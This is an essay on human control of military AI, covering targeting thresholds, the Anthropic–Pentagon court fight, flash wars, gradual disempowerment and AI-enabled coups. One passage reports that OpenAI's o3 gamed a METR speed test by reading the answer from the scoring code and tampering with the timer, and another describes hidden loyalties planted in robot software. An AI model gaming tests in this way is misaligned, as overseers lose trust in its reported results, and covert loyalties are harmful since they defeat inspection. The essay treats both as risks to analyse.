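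Command is more like the pilots' thinking than their handling of the controls, so it may be the kind of skill that fades faster. There is little direct evidence, because it is hard to measure whether a colonel has become worse at judging a battle. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of supervisors also applies to armies, where the damage would take longer to show. If captains now mostly check plans that software wrote, an army may not discover what they failed to learn until they are generals, some 20 years later, and it can't then hire experienced replacements from elsewhere.

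### Remedies

Training is the remedy governments mention most often. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration that calls for it, and the West Point results are mildly encouraging. But training can't give an officer information that isn't on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues report that an AI's explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or overly demanding, especially among people who know little about AI, and that designs work best when they make people verify the output independently. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think for themselves, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received simple explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An army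 that lets its officers choose their software will therefore probably not get the version that best protects them from following wrong suggestions.

Armies could test targeting officers the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport software adds pictures of guns and knives to some X-ray images of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A targeting staff could add known errors to the queue, such as a clinic labelled as a military site, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from striking it. If officers rejected 20 of 50 planted errors, their commander would know that human approval stops about 40% of such mistakes, and if they rejected none, that the software was making the decisions.

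People need to practise without the machine to keep their skills. Casner's pilots seemed to keep their thinking skills better when they actively followed the flight instead of letting their minds wander. A military staff could write every tenth plan by hand and compare it with the software's version, which would also give officers a basis for disagreeing with the nine plans the software writes alone. This takes time, and a staff at war will be tempted to skip it.

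## Who controls a weapon through its design, and could machines take over that work?

When an officer has 86 seconds and an out-of-date file, whoever decided how often staff must recheck old files has more control over the strike than the officer does. People who think autonomous weapons can be acceptable argue more generally that humans can stay in control through design, testing, rules and planning, even if nobody approves each shot.

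### The wider loop in the UN talks

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs (AIV) and international law (CAVV), counts the whole targeting process as part of the wider loop. That process includes setting objectives, choosing weapons and considering the likely harm to civilians. A commander who launches a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, leaves the narrow loop, but has already decided to use force against this kind of radar, in this area, for the next few hours.

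The Dutch government adopted the idea in a reply published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, and brought it to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In 2018 the chair of those talks, the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill, listed the points at which people influence a weapon, from political direction before development to assessment after use.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle 15 seconds from a residential area. The drone requests permission to strike, but the operator is still deciding when it fires, one second before the vehicle would arrive, and kills six noncombatants. The operator could have done very little in that time, but whoever allowed the drone to fire without an answer had far longer to think and could have prevented all six deaths. Just Security's *Embedded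 Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that operators have, in some ways, less control than designers or commanders.

### What distant decisions miss

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which the British roboticist Noel Sharkey helped to found, told the UN talks that a commander must be able to "perceive and react to any change or unanticipated situations" since the attack was planned, and to call it off quickly. No early decision can meet this requirement, because an attack that was lawful when planned may be a crime by the time it happens if the soldiers it targets have surrendered or a school bus has parked beside them.

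AIV and CAVV reply that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult. That is true, but a catapult's stone lands within seconds, roughly where somebody aimed it, whereas an autonomous weapon may search for hours and then strike a place its commander never looked at.

If civilian vehicles that the software could mistake for a target enter the search area at random, once an hour on average, the chance of meeting at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−t). That is 15% for a ten-minute search and 99.8% for a six-hour one. Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", warns that the risk grows with the length of the search, the size of the area, the breadth of the target description and the number of things that might fit it. Sharkey's objection is therefore strong against a drone that hunts lorries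 near a town all day, but weak against a ship's gun that guards open sea for an hour.

Dutch politicians had the same argument. According to a record published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the GroenLinks party said the government should insist on at least a human on the loop, who can interrupt an attack. The government answered that it already rejected fully autonomous weapons, those outside human control altogether. This rules out very little, because the 2015 report counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it sets its own military objective and chooses when and where to deploy. AIV and CAVV thought it unlikely that any state would want such a weapon.

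The report's other conditions are more demanding. Commanders must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the army must test the weapon realistically and train its users. AIV and CAVV (2021) later urged the Netherlands to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

### The life of one weapon

Work on a hypothetical drone that circles for up to six hours and attacks mobile rocket launchers would begin with political decisions. A defence minister would ask parliament for the money and decide whether the drone may ever attack without approval.

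Officers then write the requirements, such as how long the weapon must fly and whether it must recognise a launcher under a camouflage net. Requirements contain assumptions that later users may not know about. The US Army originally designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. The radar therefore looked for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

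Engineers next collect and label pictures of launchers and other vehicles. If most of the launchers in the pictures are on sand, the software may learn that a long lorry on sand is a launcher. If nobody thought to include lorries with cranes, the software has to classify them without examples. The engineers also set the level of confidence at which the drone attacks.

Testers then find out how often the drone is wrong, and lawyers review whether the army can use it lawfully. Once troops have the drone, the wording on its display can also affect their decisions. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not.

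For each drone mission, a commander sets the area, the hours and the permitted targets. After a bad strike, investigators need to know what the drone detected and why it fired, but they can find out only if its designers made it record that information. Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, complained that existing unmanned weapons did not do this.

### Setting the threshold

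The drone's software gives each vehicle a score, and the drone attacks when the score is high enough. Suppose it detects 1,000 vehicles in a district, of which 50 are launchers and 950 are lorries, buses and tractors.

| Score required to attack | Launchers attacked | Launchers missed | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 2 | 95 | 66% |
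| 80% | 40 | 10 | 19 | 32% |
| 95% | 25 | 25 | 2 | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% spares 76 other vehicles and lets eight more launchers escape, a trade most commanders would probably accept. Raising it to 95% spares only 17 more vehicles and lets another 15 launchers escape and fire at someone.

If each mistaken attack kills three people and each launcher that escapes kills two, the 95% threshold leads to 56 deaths and the 80% threshold to 77. If each escaped launcher kills ten people instead, the 80% threshold leads to fewer deaths, 157 compared with 256. Both calculations count every death equally, but the victims would be on different sides, and a commander might weigh their deaths differently. The law also sets its own limits on harm to civilians.

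Whoever sets the threshold decides how many wrong vehicles to attack for each launcher destroyed. That is a command decision, even if an engineer makes it years before the war, and the engineer may not realise it. One standard way to choose a threshold is to maximise the F1 score, which is 2T / (2T + M + W), where T is the number of targets hit, M the number missed and W the number of wrong objects hit. The formula gives equal weight to a missed launcher and a destroyed bus. In this example, the score is highest at the 80% threshold, at 0.73, compared with 0.65 at 95% and 0.50 at 50%.

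A test report can also hide the decision from the commander. In a trial with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the 80% threshold would produce 400 correct attacks and 10 mistakes, so 98% of the drone's attacks would be correct. In the district, only 68% are correct because launchers are rare there. The engineer knows the drone's error rates but not the district, and the commander may know only the district. Setting the threshold well requires knowing both, so it should probably change from mission to mission.

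### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private firms now do much of this design work, and they can change a system already in use, as Palantir did with Maven after the Minab strike. Their contracts can also restrict what an army does with the software. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, went to court over two such restrictions.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,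 and an under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, threatening otherwise to declare the company a supply chain risk or to invoke a law that would compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

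Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside one supply chain designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government won the other case on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that two of the three appeals judges thought a company could create a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The third, Karen Henderson, replied that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

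By then, the Pentagon was already moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent reported that month that a bipartisan group of former officials had urged the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

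Anthropic had less control over Claude than the argument suggested. According to Lin's ruling, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before approving it. But Anthropic trained each new version, and the appeals court's majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of these judges called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. This worry applies to every supplier, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

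Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception, which would work badly during an attack.

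The argument is weaker on reliability. Elections can't determine whether a model can distinguish a launcher from a lorry, and a manufacturer that knows how its product fails should tell its customers. A right to all lawful uses also leaves much undecided, since thresholds of 80% and 95% might both be lawful. Amodei and Michael were negotiating a limit on autonomous warfare by email, though a legislature could have debated it in public.

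### When machines write the software

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. The evidence about military systems is much thinner. According to Lin's ruling, defence contractors supply products that include Claude or that they created partly with Anthropic's technology. The ruling does not identify the products or specify whether any are weapons, and the civilian figures do not show how much of a missile's software AI wrote.

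Most of the work on the imaginary drone looks suitable for automation. Writing code has a fairly clear goal, and a programmer learns within minutes whether a program runs. AI can also label pictures, generate images of launchers in snow, and run thousands of simulated missions. It could calculate the whole threshold table faster than an engineer and draft the requirements, though mistakes in the requirements might not appear until the drone is used in a war.

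After the table is calculated, someone still has to decide how many mistaken strikes on buses to accept for each launcher destroyed. A model told to "choose a sensible threshold" will choose one, and if nobody asks how, the machine has made the command decision. An engineer in a hurry could cause this with one vague instruction, without any government authorising it.

Having machines also do the testing creates another problem. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software and returned it instead of calculating it, and it also interfered with the timer. A weapon's software could pass its tests in the same way, and a commander would see only the high score.

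A second AI can check the first, but both may miss the same errors. In a 1986 study by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided when an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Models trained on similar texts may well be closer to the second case.

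### What a reviewer can still check

A reviewer can't read all the code, because one million lines would take about 83 working weeks at 300 lines an hour, a typical pace for careful review. But they can read the requirements, the threshold and the reasons given for it, which might fill a few pages.

People can also collect their own test cases and keep them out of reach of the software and the machines that wrote it. To show with 95% confidence that the drone attacks fewer than 0.2% of other vehicles, testers need to try it on about 1,500 of them without it attacking any. That is expensive but feasible for an army. But the test vehicles have to resemble those in the war zone, and the enemy may disguise its launchers as something the testers never included.

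Engineers can enforce some limits without trusting the drone's main software. A small separate program can disarm the drone when it leaves its permitted area or has flown for six hours. Engineers can make this program short enough for a person to read, and a computer can check a proof that it never allows an attack outside the area, provided the drone's position reading is accurate. Nobody can write a similar proof that the drone attacks only launchers, because nobody can define a launcher precisely enough in terms of pixels in an image.

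All these checks apply to only one version of the software. Engineers have to train a new model to replace one like Claude, because they can't patch it as they would ordinary software. If a company releases a new version every three months and a proper test takes four months, the army has to shorten the test or use software that is already out of date.

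## Will speed and rivalry push humans out of command and political control?

An army that spends four months testing new software risks falling behind an enemy that spends one. Other human checks on machines also take time, which a rival can save by dropping them. Some military writers therefore think people will lose command of war even if no government wants this, because they expect forces that take people out of decisions to defeat those that don't.

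### The displacement argument

Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, warned that new military systems would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and would create an environment too complex for humans to direct. One sign of the change was a US Senate committee's goal, set in 2000, that a third of deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The United States missed both targets by a wide margin, though Adams's forecast could still come true.

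John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, call such a war "hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their picture of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen expect "the minimization of human decision-making" in most processes of war. People would still give broad instructions, which machines would turn into thousands of separate decisions.

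Chinese officers have described something similar. Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, wrote of a battlefield "singularity", when human thinking can't keep up with combat and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. Western readers know this idea mainly through a 2017 report by the American analyst Elsa Kania. A rival may plan against the idea even though an officer's article isn't government policy.

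Lacey (2026) goes further than any of them in *Humanity's Last Order*, expecting AI to control at least the decisive early engagements of American wars after 2030. Lacey also predicts that any military that keeps people in, or even on, the loop will lose. This prediction depends on AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on cautious assumptions.

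Lacey's evidence from current wars is mostly about speed. Maven, the American targeting system, made targeting five times faster, and adding Claude made it ten times faster again. But Iran, which had nothing comparable to Maven, was still attacking American forces months after the 13,000 strikes that this speed made possible. This suggests that fast targeting is not enough to decide a war.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. It assumes only that handing over each small decision brings some advantage, and that armies copy whoever is winning. This could happen even if machines were no wiser than generals and nobody wanted them in command. After enough decisions have been handed over, a general might still sign the orders but be unable to change much in them.

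### Speed, numbers and complexity

Adams's warning combines three problems, which need different remedies. Speed is the most familiar. Military writers often describe a decision as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a term from the American fighter pilot John Boyd. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* points out that the whole loop runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. If the machine's steps take 10 seconds and approval takes another 50, an army that requires approval acts once a minute, while a rival that doesn't require it acts six times. More staff won't help, because two officers can't approve one decision in half the time. People can avoid the delay only by deciding earlier, as a warship's crew does when it writes firing rules before an attack.

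Large numbers of drones make human control difficult even when each decision can be made slowly. Suppose every drone needs a human decision once every five minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds. One operator can handle ten drones, so 1,000 drones need 100 operators on duty and 100,000 drones need 10,000. An army could in principle train that many, but Husain and Allen expect software to prevail over human operators because anyone can copy it cheaply, which makes the supply of machine decisions nearly unlimited. An army short of operators can also have one person approve a mission for a whole group of drones, which keeps a human decision but makes it less detailed.

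Complexity is the hardest of the three to fix, because more time and more staff may not help. Ten units form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and 1,000 units form 499,500. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) reports that American strategists argued that growing sensor data and faster battles were making it nearly impossible for people to follow important developments. Generals have never followed everything themselves, and in the 1944 Normandy landings they relied on their staffs to understand the details. Relying on software is different if nobody on the staff understands the plan either.

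### A game between two armies

The rivalry part of the argument is easier to examine with invented numbers. Two armies each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate decisions to machines. If both keep approval, each gets 3 points. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage and each gets 2. A delegating army also loses c points, where c is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

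| One army's choice | Its points if the rival keeps approval | Its points if the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 3 | 1 |
| Delegate | 4 − c | 2 − c |

In both columns, delegating is better when c is below 1 and keeping approval is better when c is above 1. So at c = 0.5, it makes sense for each army to delegate whatever it expects the other to do, but each ends up with 1.5 points instead of the 3 it would have had if both had kept approval. At c = 1.5, neither army wants to delegate, so rivalry doesn't push people out.

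The armies act on their estimates of c, which may be wrong. If c is really 1.5 but both think it is 0.5, both delegate and each gets only half a point. They may also ignore damage to others. Suppose each army's accidents do 1.6 points of damage, half of it to the rival. Each army counts only its own 0.8, which is below 1, so it delegates. It then also loses 0.8 from the rival's accidents, which leaves it with 0.4.

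Delegation is also more attractive to an army that expects to be destroyed if it keeps human approval while its rival delegates. Keeping approval then earns it 0 points instead of 1, so it will delegate at any c below 2.

In the game, delegation is a single choice, but a military can delegate one task and keep another. A ship's gun that defends against missiles over open sea gains a lot from speed, and an accident would do little harm. An accidental nuclear launch would do enormous harm. Rivalry could therefore push people out of missile defence at sea but leave them in control of nuclear launch.

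### What accidents might cost

Nobody has measured c for a war between two heavily automated armies, because no such war has happened. The accidents on record mostly involved one side's machines. Patriot's mistakes in 2003 killed three allied airmen, a small loss compared with the harm its missile intercepts prevented. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026 did almost no harm because people caught it, but Keating notes that such an error between the United States and China could cause a world war. Most of the expected harm may therefore come from rare accidents that no army has yet had.

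Paul Scharre, the analyst who argued for centaurs, and others fear a "flash war", in which automated forces on two sides react to each other and escalate before anybody can intervene. Two booksellers' simple pricing programs escalated in a similar way on Amazon in 2011. One program priced a biology textbook at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, while the other priced it at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round, until one copy cost more than $23 million.

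The term "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse. An automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped to end it by giving buyers time to return. Two enemies have no shared exchange that could pause their weapons in the same way. Each could program its own weapons to stop after, say, three automatic shots, but an enemy that discovered the limit would get past it by sending four missiles.

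In 2020 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, reported that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation in a wargame set in East Asia. A single game can show how a war might start this way, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

If two automatic forces can provoke each other, c depends on what the rival does. Suppose c is 0.5 when one army delegates and 1.5 when both do. Against a rival that keeps human approval, an army that delegates earns 3.5 points instead of 3. Against a rival that has already delegated, it earns 0.5 instead of 1. Each army therefore wants to delegate first and have the other hold back. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

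In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public about automated nuclear threats in an imaginary crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. These threats could seem more credible than threats that left the decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down. An automatic launcher removes the chance that a leader will lose their nerve, so the danger of an accident is part of what makes the threat work. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous for the same reason.

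This result means that the prospect of a severe accident won't always deter governments from delegating to machines. But the respondents could take for granted that the system was automatic. A real government would have to prove to its enemy that nobody could switch the launcher off, which is difficult because an off switch might be a single line of code.

The Soviet Union's partly automatic system, Perimeter, was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it didn't use it to make threats. Once leaders had switched it on, Perimeter would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command. Some historians think this gave leaders a reason to wait before reacting to a warning, because they could count on retaliation even if the warning was real. Automation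 can therefore give people more time to decide, as well as less.

### Slow loops around fast ones

Much of war is also too slow for a few minutes of human approval to matter. A cargo ship sailing at 37 kilometres an hour takes about 12 days to carry ammunition the 11,000 kilometres from San Diego to Taiwan. If planning the voyage takes three days, software that plans it instantly shortens the operation from 15 days to 12. Waiting an hour for human approval would then lengthen the operation by about a third of one per cent. Governments also need time to win votes, consult allies and find out what the enemy wants.

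This answers Lacey only in part, because the prediction is mainly about early engagements. If missiles could sink most of a fleet within an hour, the supply ships might have few, if any, warships left to supply.

A fast decision loop can also operate inside a slow one. For example, a ship's gun can fire in seconds under a permission that a government gave months earlier and can withdraw. Even in Husain and Allen's version of hyperwar, people still set the broad aims.

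Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may kill friendly soldiers or start a fight at the wrong time. IEET's *Terminating the Terminator*, a 2013 essay by the ethicist Wendell Wallach, observes that military leaders, like other people, don't want war to go beyond human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at the time referred eight times to minimising failures that could cause unintended engagements or loss of control. But generals who are losing may accept weapons they rejected in peacetime.

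Earlier forecasts that technology would make human skill unimportant in combat have also failed. Herr (2015) describes one from the 1960s in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* American planners thought guided missiles had made close dogfights obsolete, and the first F-4 fighters had no gun. But the missiles often missed over Vietnam, and pilots who had hardly practised dogfighting did badly. After the US Navy opened its Top Gun school in 1969, it shot down several times as many enemy aircraft for each one it lost. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because those missiles couldn't improve at the thinking part of a pilot's job.

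### How tactics can limit politics

James Johnson, a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that fast tactical decisions will stay under slower political control. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he argues that keeping AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects. Suppose a border drone mistakes a patrol for an attack and kills twelve soldiers at three in the morning. A minister who wakes at six can still apologise, wait or prepare for war, but it is too late to keep the border calm.

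Plans can limit politicians in this way even when armies move only as fast as trains. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, misled by a telegram suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war, wanted to send the German army east against Russia instead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The Kaiser had the authority to decide, but the only usable plan was the one staff officers had prepared years earlier. A government could be in the same position if its software had prepared only one war plan in detail.

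Johnson also expects AI to disturb the relationship between senior and junior officers, and describes two opposite tendencies in a shorter version of the argument for CSIS. Junior leaders may become "strategic corporals" who must judge during a fight whether an AI's recommendation is reliable, lawful and politically wise. Better live information may also turn senior officers into "tactical generals" who interfere in small battles, as commanders in helicopters did over Vietnam. Junior officers would then get less practice at deciding for themselves, just when jamming might cut them off from headquarters and force them to do so.

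Johnson concludes that people become more important as AI spreads. Part of the argument is that machines can't reason flexibly in new situations, a claim that newer models have weakened. Johnson also argues that tactical decisions have political effects. This doesn't depend on the claim about reasoning, and the argument could even become stronger if better models fire faster. But an army may still automate a task that needs human judgement and discover the problem later.

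*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes AI as sharing choices and actions with people rather than replacing them, in proportions that vary with the system. This seems to describe current armies better than displacement does. With this kind of sharing, people could lose much of their influence while keeping their jobs.

### Gradual disempowerment

If people can lose influence over a battle this way, they might also lose influence over a government. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken human control of the economy, culture and the state without a rebellion or a sudden takeover.

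The argument starts from two ways people keep institutions in line. They make explicit choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that wants taxes, workers and soldiers has to keep enough of its citizens healthy, productive and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government needs its citizens less. Elections may continue, but officials would have fewer reasons to respond to the results, and companies that own the machines would have more money to influence politics.

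Military history offers some support. In 1918, after Britain had conscripted millions of men, parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. Governments had other reasons too, and conscripts in many dictatorships gained no such right. Oil states are another partial test, because a government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. Several Gulf monarchies allow little political opposition, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for tax, at least if it still needs them for most other things.

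*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces. Commanders who compare human operators with faster, cheaper machines will conclude that they should replace the operators, and refusing may look irresponsible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes humans losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Officials who reviewed each purchase separately would approve them all.

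*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up rather well lately, but the objection also applies to politics and institutions, since voters, unions, courts and generals can react while a gradual process is under way. Those who expect disempowerment reply that each reaction would give the country's rivals an advantage. As in the two-army game, whether they are right depends on how large that advantage is.

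*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines doesn't by itself prove either condition. An army that relies on planning software could give it up after some painful months if it still trained planners, but not if it had closed its staff college twenty years earlier. The Pentagon showed that a government can still drop an AI supplier when it began moving its classified work off Claude in 2026, but it moved the work to other AI suppliers rather than back to people.

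Armed forces have at least a partial solution to gradual disempowerment, although Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, writes that there seem to be no good proposed solutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that preserving human authority even in rival states may serve everyone's security better than leaving AI unchecked. In the game, an army gets 3 points instead of 1 when its rival also keeps human approval, so it has a selfish reason to help its rival stay in control of its own weapons. But it is hard to check whether a rival has kept human approval, because a missile that waits for approval looks exactly like one that doesn't.

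### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers can check political leaders by refusing to shoot, though few constitutions mention this. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal against them. Conscripts who heard it on transistor radios refused to follow rebel officers, and the coup collapsed within days.

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which now constrains even dictators. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person or a small group, who would no longer have to persuade anyone else. Someone could also give the robots' software a hidden loyalty that every inspection missed, so that they changed sides later. Davidson and his co-authors expect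 armies to be cautious about fully autonomous systems but think competition could push armies to deploy them without enough safeguards.

An army that replaced its commanders with software would lose a safeguard against coups. Suppose that a coup needs twenty unit commanders to go along, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the same software runs all twenty units, the plotters have to get past only one obstacle. The chance with real commanders would be well above 12%, because they watch one another and a plot can survive a few refusals, but twenty commanders would still be harder to get past than one program.

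Soldiers' refusal to obey orders is not a very reliable check. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and found other commanders, and troops killed at least several hundred people. Soldiers also refuse lawful orders, and they have carried out most of history's coups.

Engineers could in principle build a more reliable check by making military AI refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as firing on a parliament. Every copy of the software would then refuse, and arrests could not intimidate it as they can soldiers. But the software would need a rule for crises in which two people claim to be president, and whoever wrote that rule or could update the software would have great power over the outcome. A defence minister may also dislike military AI that can refuse orders. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over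 contract terms that were much less restrictive. Dividing control over updates between the military, the legislature and the courts would make a seizure of power harder, but it would also slow urgent repairs.

Today's armed robots still need many people who could refuse to take part in an unlawful operation. Ukraine's, for example, depend on operators and mechanics. As machines take over more of the infantry's work, the power to stop such an operation shifts to people in workshops, control rooms and data centres, who may never see the crowd that the robots are facing.

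### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Reuters' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), the armed forces have eleven combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019. Hegseth justified the new command by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Writers who expect machines to displace human commanders make a similar argument about the speed of war, but Hegseth was criticising procurement.

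The published mission of the new U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command is mostly about buying and supplying machines, rather than handing battles to them as its name suggests. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it, that it will have some of the powers of a separate service, and that it will link soldiers with engineers and companies so they can adapt equipment quickly. Decisions and money are supposed to move closer to frontline units. The military departments are also creating careers for specialists in autonomous warfare, and Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component. So far, the command creates jobs for people and gives some of them more decisions to make.

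The Pentagon's spending request is a clearer sign of rivalry. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon wants to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command* breaks the request down as $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems. More than a quarter of the money would therefore go to countering drones, and an unstated part of the rest would buy systems that people operate remotely.

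Congress had been moving in the same direction. In June, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that a Senate committee's defence bill already proposed such a command under a four-star general. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, so legislators can evidently want both more autonomous weapons and human control over them.

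Setting up the command is itself a slow process. It needs legislation, and its leaders aim to have it working by 1 October 2027, a year after the announcement. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives officials until the end of December to discuss the new powers with Congress and until 7 January to nominate a commander. Under the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. The command might then begin work without the law that was meant to create it, and officials, rather than machines, would have bypassed Congress to save time.

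## Which decisions have states reserved for humans, and on what grounds?

Governments can resist the pressure to delegate by reserving certain decisions for humans in advance. They have gone furthest with nuclear weapons. For other weapons, they have mostly called for human judgement without specifying how much, and few of their rules are binding.

| Instrument | What it reserves for people | Legal force |
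|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Steps critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
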